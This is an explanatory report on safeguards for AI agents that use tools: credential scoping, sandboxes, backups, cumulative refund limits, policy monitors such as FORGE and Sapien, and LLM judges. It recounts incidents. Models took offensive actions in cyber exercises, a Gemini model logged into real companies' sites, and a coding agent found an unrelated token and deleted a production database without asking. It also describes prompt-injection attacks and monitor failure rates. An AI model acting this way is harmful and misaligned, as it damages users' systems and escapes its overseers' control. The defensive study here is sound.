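Telling a model clearly that a system is real may not be enough to prevent harmful actions. After more serious incidents in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic changed the wording of one transcript so that the setting looked more plainly real. Claude Mythos 5 went on the offensive anyway, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Misreading the setting therefore can't fully explain the behaviour. The models had instructions to carry out a cyberattack, and Anthropic considers such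 behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Google had a related incident in May. Bot Mutiny reports that during a cybersecurity test, a Gemini model guessed credentials and got into the websites of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time. A correctly guessed password looks the same to a website as one the owner typed.

### A deleted database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* dates the deletion to 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday,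 April 25", but the Friday was the 24th.

The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. According to Crane's account, relayed by Botcrawl, the agent then searched files unrelated to its task, found a token for Railway's programming interface, and used it to delete the wrong volume.

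The authority-bearing argument was the volume's identifier. As far as the published accounts show, the call passed every check, since the volume existed and the token's scope was broad enough to delete it. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that the programming interface ran such deletions immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway already had a delayed-deletion feature, but a call through this interface bypassed it.

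The deletion also removed the volume-level backups and disrupted PocketOS for about 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data and has since extended its 48-hour delay to cover deletions of this kind.

The agent seems to have made both kinds of mistake. Deleting a disk is a poor remedy for a credential mismatch, so the decision would have been doubtful with any identifier. With the identifier it used, the deletion caused an outage for PocketOS's customers. The sequence of events comes largely from Crane's account. The written "confession" in the title adds little to that account, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and it may not match what led to the call.

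### Limiting the damage when the value is wrong

Some safeguards work even if nobody notices that a value is wrong. A token valid only for the staging environment would have blocked the PocketOS deletion because the volume was outside staging. Everything in staging would still have been at risk, but that is usually acceptable.

Narrowing the agent's own token is not enough if the agent can find another. The PocketOS token was reportedly in an unrelated file, and Claude Mythos 5 took one from a public web page. Developers also have to keep other credentials out of every place the agent can read. For some tools, a token can only be narrowed so far. One that covers only the logged-in customer's orders, for example, would still let the agent refund the wrong order.

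Separate test and live accounts give similar protection to a whole environment. An agent that confuses the two will get an error if no credential works in both. The separation also has to cover destinations, because a test copy of the returns system that contains real customers' e-mail addresses can still send them messages. An agent that does useful work will eventually need the live account, and the separation doesn't protect anything there.

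A sandbox restricts what the agent's code can reach. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of recent evaluations for escapes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its sandbox tooling to reach off-limits outside resources. The search found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic has added a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

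Sandboxes suit coding and testing better than customer service. If the web pages in Anthropic's test had been offline copies, the homicide tip would have reached no one. The company has since moved some of its public evaluations offline. A refund tool can't be isolated this way because its purpose is to move money outside the sandbox.

Delayed deletion gives people time to reverse a mistake. It doesn't prevent an outage while the data is unavailable, and it helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the time runs out. PocketOS could hardly have missed the loss of its production database, but Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, far longer than Railway's 48-hour window. A shop could also hold refunds for a day, but a customer may not report a refund that is too large. If the agent's own credential can cancel the delay, a second wrong call could remove the protection.

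Backups need to be stored where the agent's credentials can't delete them. PocketOS had backups, but the call that deleted the volume also deleted them. A copy in a separate account, with a credential that never appears on the agent's machine, would have survived. With nightly backups, the company could still lose up to a day of reservations. If a wrong change goes unnoticed for long enough, every backup the company still keeps will contain it.

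Restoring a database doesn't reverse what has already happened outside it, and can make matters worse. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $149 in the morning and deletes the orders database in the afternoon. The shop restores the previous night's copy, which has no record of the refund. The payment service has already sent the money, but a rule that subtracts earlier refunds from the price would now allow the same $149 again.

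## Permitted text and sequences of permitted calls

An agent can refund the right order for the right amount and still do harm, either through the note it attaches or by issuing many refunds that are acceptable individually but harmful in total. A check on one field of one call misses both problems.

### Harm in a permitted field

A content field has to accept almost any text. Ordinary code can check the text's length and format, but not whether it is true, private or safe to run. IntentFlow, for example, stopped every attack on recipients and file paths, but 24 of 32 attacks on content fields succeeded.

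Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks of this kind to test Sapien. In one, a student asks for a walking route across campus, and the attacker wants the route to pass through dangerous construction zones. In another, the agent compiles interview feedback and turns a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. In both cases, the agent writes to the file the user asked for, so a rule on the file path wouldn't block the call. Some harmful text doesn't pass through a tool. One AgentDojo attacker only wants the agent to output a certain sentence, and that goal accounts for 36% of the AgentDojo attacks that Sapien's policies left possible.

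Private information can leak through a field that the task needs. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give an example with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that several people can reach through different messaging channels. A manager asks whether Alex is free this week, and the agent drafts a reply that mentions doctor's appointments and stress over a failed pitch. The manager is allowed to know when Alex is busy, but not why. Their monitor, FORGE, uses a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence. Because it does, FORGE blocks the draft, and the agent writes a version with only the times. The model that rewrites the reply receives the rejected draft and the objection but not Alex's records, so it can remove private details but has no source for new ones. This is a worked example, not a measurement. Palumbo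 and colleagues accept that a cleverly worded reply could get through, and describe the check's error rate under attack as an open problem.

An agent can write faulty code in a file it is allowed to edit. In another of the team's examples, a coding agent adds a search feature that has an SQL injection flaw, and the project's tests pass because none of them tries malicious input. FORGE's rule blocks publication until a security scanner has passed every edit, and a scan that ran before the edit doesn't count. To enforce this, FORGE checks the order of events, which software can do reliably, instead of judging the code itself. The scanner finds the flaw and the agent repairs it, but flaws that the scanner misses still get through.

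### Thirty refunds of $100

Enforcing a limit on total refunds also requires tracking earlier calls. If the shop only caps each refund at $100, thirty accepted calls can pay out $3,000.

FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the later ones it may have influenced. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from a database, and can refer to anything in that history. One rule for the coding agent adds up the lines in all unscanned edits and blocks further edits once the total exceeds 1,000.

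A refund rule could use the same kind of sum. Let *S* be the total already refunded in the conversation, *a* the amount of the proposed refund, and $500 the limit. A direct copy of the coding rule would refuse when *S* > 500. Five refunds of $100 bring *S* to exactly 500, so the sixth still passes and only the seventh fails, after the shop has paid $600. The overshoot matters little for code, because the agent has to scan everything before publishing anyway. For money, the rule should include the proposed amount and refuse when

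*S* + *a* > 500.

The sixth call now gives 600, so the rule refuses it and the total stays at $500.

The corrected rule can still fail if the model proposes several calls at once. When Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on simulated airline customer service, about 34% of turns with tool calls contained more than one call. If the shop has paid $400 and the software checks two $100 refunds before paying either, both checks use *S* = 400 and both refunds pass. The refund tool can prevent this by approving each refund and adding it to the total in a single step.

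The sum also covers only one session's history. It would start from zero in each of thirty conversations with one $100 refund each, so a limit per customer or per day needs a total from the shop's own database. FORGE's rules can use such outside facts, but Datalog has no built-in support for time, so developers must track dates themselves.

A Sapien policy that permits one order lookup followed by one refund does not permit a second refund. If a task needs an unknown number of refunds, the policy can allow repetition, and a condition could add up the completed calls, which Sapien keeps in a list. But the list lasts only as long as the task, so an agent that handles thirty requests as separate tasks starts each one with an empty list.

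An earlier call can also change which value a rule accepts. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file. FORGE can identify that file from the file listing and refuse to delete any other. But after the deletion, the agent may read the listing again, and the file that was second-largest is now the largest. Palumbo and colleagues therefore added a rule that refuses a deletion if any listing in the history shows a different file as the largest.

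### Reading a record and posting a summary

Two different permitted calls can also produce an unwanted result together. A developer may allow an agent to read private records and to send summaries to outsiders, but not want the summaries to include the contents of the records.

One FORGE policy blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted content and sensitive data. In the test, a document about another company contained planted instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address. GPT-4.1-mini sent them in all five trials, although its prompt prohibited leaking data. With the policy in force, nothing leaked and the agent still completed the five harmless tasks. The average time per task rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds, partly because the agent retried after being blocked. Five trials of one attack can't establish a rate, but the rule itself guarantees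 the block if the labels are right and every message passes through FORGE.

The rule blocks a message only when both conditions are met. If an agent reads a patient's record and mistakenly sends a summary to the wrong outsider, the rule allows the message because the history contains no untrusted content. A stricter policy, which also prevented every leak in the test, allows messages only to people whose security clearance is at least as high as the agent's. It would block this message if the outsider's clearance were lower.

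Like FIDES, FORGE treats everything the model has read as a possible influence on what it writes, so it can also block harmless messages. Palumbo and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, comparing two policies that were each added to a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. The information-flow policy, taken from FIDES, blocks important calls once the agent has read untrusted content. The provenance policy checks individual arguments and whether the user asked for that kind of action.

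| Defence | Attacks AgentDojo counts as successful | Attacks that took effect | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With information-flow policy | 0.6% | 0.3% | 33.2% |
| With provenance policy | 0.9% | 0.2% | 62.5% |

The test used AgentDojo's ordinary agent, without the variables in which FIDES hides untrusted text, so the 33.2% doesn't fairly represent FIDES as a whole. The provenance policy still blocked about a quarter of the tasks that the agent could otherwise complete. Every attack that succeeded against either policy got the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call.

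Rules made for one business hinder agents much less. On τ²-bench, FORGE raised average task completion for three frontier models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. A typical check took less than a millisecond, and model costs rose by less than 4%. However, the airline rules accept a customer's confirmation from anywhere in the history, for any reservation, so a "yes" to an extra bag could count as consent to a later cancellation.

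Sapien's checks in code are just as fast, but its runs take longer. On Toolathlon's long tasks, an average run took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On tasks the agent completed both ways, it needed about 20% fewer steps with Sapien, probably because the policy also served as a plan, but this didn't make up for the time spent writing the policy.

### Models that judge a proposed call

Another approach is to show a language model each proposed call, along with the user's request and the conversation so far, and ask whether the call is safe. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a benchmark for testing models in this role. TS-Bench labels individual calls in recorded agent runs and puts permitted tools with risky arguments in a separate category from tools that are harmful in themselves.

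The part of TS-Bench most relevant to that category comes from AgentDojo and has 868 safe calls and 352 unsafe ones. The error rates below follow from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

| Judge | Unsafe calls missed | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 62.2% |
| ShieldAgent-THU | 2.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 25.5% |
| TS-Guard | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 78.1% | 3.8% |
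| Qwen3Guard-8B | 98.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o caught every unsafe call but also flagged most of the legitimate ones. Mou and colleagues found that when the history contained a planted instruction, several judges tended to flag whatever the agent did next. The two models at the bottom were made to moderate chat text and let most of the unsafe calls through. The team's own model, TS-Guard, best balances catching unsafe calls with allowing legitimate ones. It was trained to decide whether the request is harmful and whether the call is linked to an attack before rating the call. Its training data included no AgentDojo runs, so this is a reasonable test of how it handles unfamiliar tasks.

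The response to a warning also affects how many tasks the agent completes. With a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo and no defence, 56.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 26.9% of the users' tasks. When TS-Guard's warnings ended the task, 1.0% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 20.8% of the tasks. When the agent received the warning and could try again, 1.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.8% of the tasks.

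*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge mainly on ordinary mistakes. Its 580 scenarios cover areas such as e-mail, calendars and customer service, and 182 of them include a complication such as missing data or a planted instruction. Before each call, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks the arguments, whether the call is relevant, and whether the agent skipped a necessary step. The agent gets up to two chances to correct a problem before the system blocks the call and alerts a person.

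An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 originally failed 151 scenarios. With the judge, it succeeded in 30 of these and failed 2 of the 429 it had passed before. Random variation between runs would have moved scenarios in both directions, so the judge probably helped, but four out of five failures remained. The 0.5% false alarm rate isn't comparable with those in the table because it counts only scenarios that ended in failure, so it misses any wrong objection the agent recovered from. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the scenarios and graded the results, although its grades agreed with human ones in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

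### When a call counts as harm

The AgentDojo results for FORGE include two success rates because the benchmark counts one of its attacks as successful when the agent attempts the calls, even if they are refused. FORGE's provenance policy refused all 110 such calls, but AgentDojo still recorded 33 successful attacks.

Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on a larger scale in *Lumen-bench*, giving 30 models requests for clearly unethical office work, such as showing only male job candidates or deleting evidence before a lawsuit. The user wanted the harm. The 21 tools were ordinary, and the team varied the language, the social pressure in the request and the system prompt over 194,400 runs.

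In 16,822 runs, the model made a call that could change something and contained at least one substantial argument. Not all of these runs were harmful. In one, a model asked to delete evidence of a data breach reported the matter to the compliance department instead. A call to filter candidates also counts, even if its list of criteria is empty and it filters nobody.

| Measure | Share of the 16,822 runs |
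|---|---|
| Call with a substantial argument | 100% |
| Harmful, according to a language model | 94.8% |
| Harmful, after correction with human labels | 82.5% |
| Changed the records of a simulated company | 74.4% |

The human correction is uncertain because it relies on one author's labels for 83 Portuguese responses, and its 95% interval runs from 69% to 93%. The last measure differs from the others in more than strictness. A report to the compliance department also changes the records, and the simulation logs some deletions of files that don't exist.

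These measures give rates between 6.4% and 8.7% of all runs. The system prompt made a bigger difference. The language model judge rated 2.8% of runs harmful when the prompt told the models to refuse unethical requests, compared with 13.6% under a neutral prompt. The choice of measure can still matter a good deal for a single model. Llama-4-Scout made substantial calls in 272 runs, and the judge rated 41 of these not harmful.

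In 8.6% of the 16,822 runs, the model refused or objected in its text but made the harmful call anyway. Alam and colleagues found the reverse, with models describing privileged actions that their calls didn't contain. A judge therefore needs to see both the text and the call's arguments.

### Combining rules with judgement

A rule in code applies consistently, but only to situations its author foresaw. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tested how well existing benchmarks cover unsafe sequences of calls. They turned the failures in three benchmarks into safety rules, added these to the agents' prompts, and generated new multi-step tasks with ordinary or ambiguous requests. For example, a search might return several matches and the agent might pick one without asking. More than 20% of the generated cases remained unsafe. The rules were only text in a prompt, so some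 of these failures may have occurred because agents ignored a rule that applied.

A judge can respond to a case that nobody wrote a rule for, but when harm is rare, most of its warnings can be false alarms. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are harmful and TS-Guard performs as it did on the AgentDojo calls. It would catch about 9 of the harmful calls and flag about 740 harmless ones. A person reviewing the warnings would spend nearly all their time on harmless calls. Sending the warnings back to the agent avoids that workload, but the agent may then drop or change a correct call.

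An attacker can also write text meant to fool the judge. Sapien limits the damage by allowing its AI checks only to refuse calls that the rest of the policy permits. If planted text causes the judge to approve a misleading summary, the summary can still go only to the permitted recipient. In their security test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that attackers could fool every such check, so their results don't show how much protection the checks would add in practice.

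The shop should use code to enforce a limit on total refunds, since checking the total requires no judgement of meaning. A judge has to check the text of notes and messages, and it will sometimes miss a neighbour's address. The shop can correct an internal note later but can't recall an e-mail, so it makes sense to hold a doubtful e-mail until an employee has read it.
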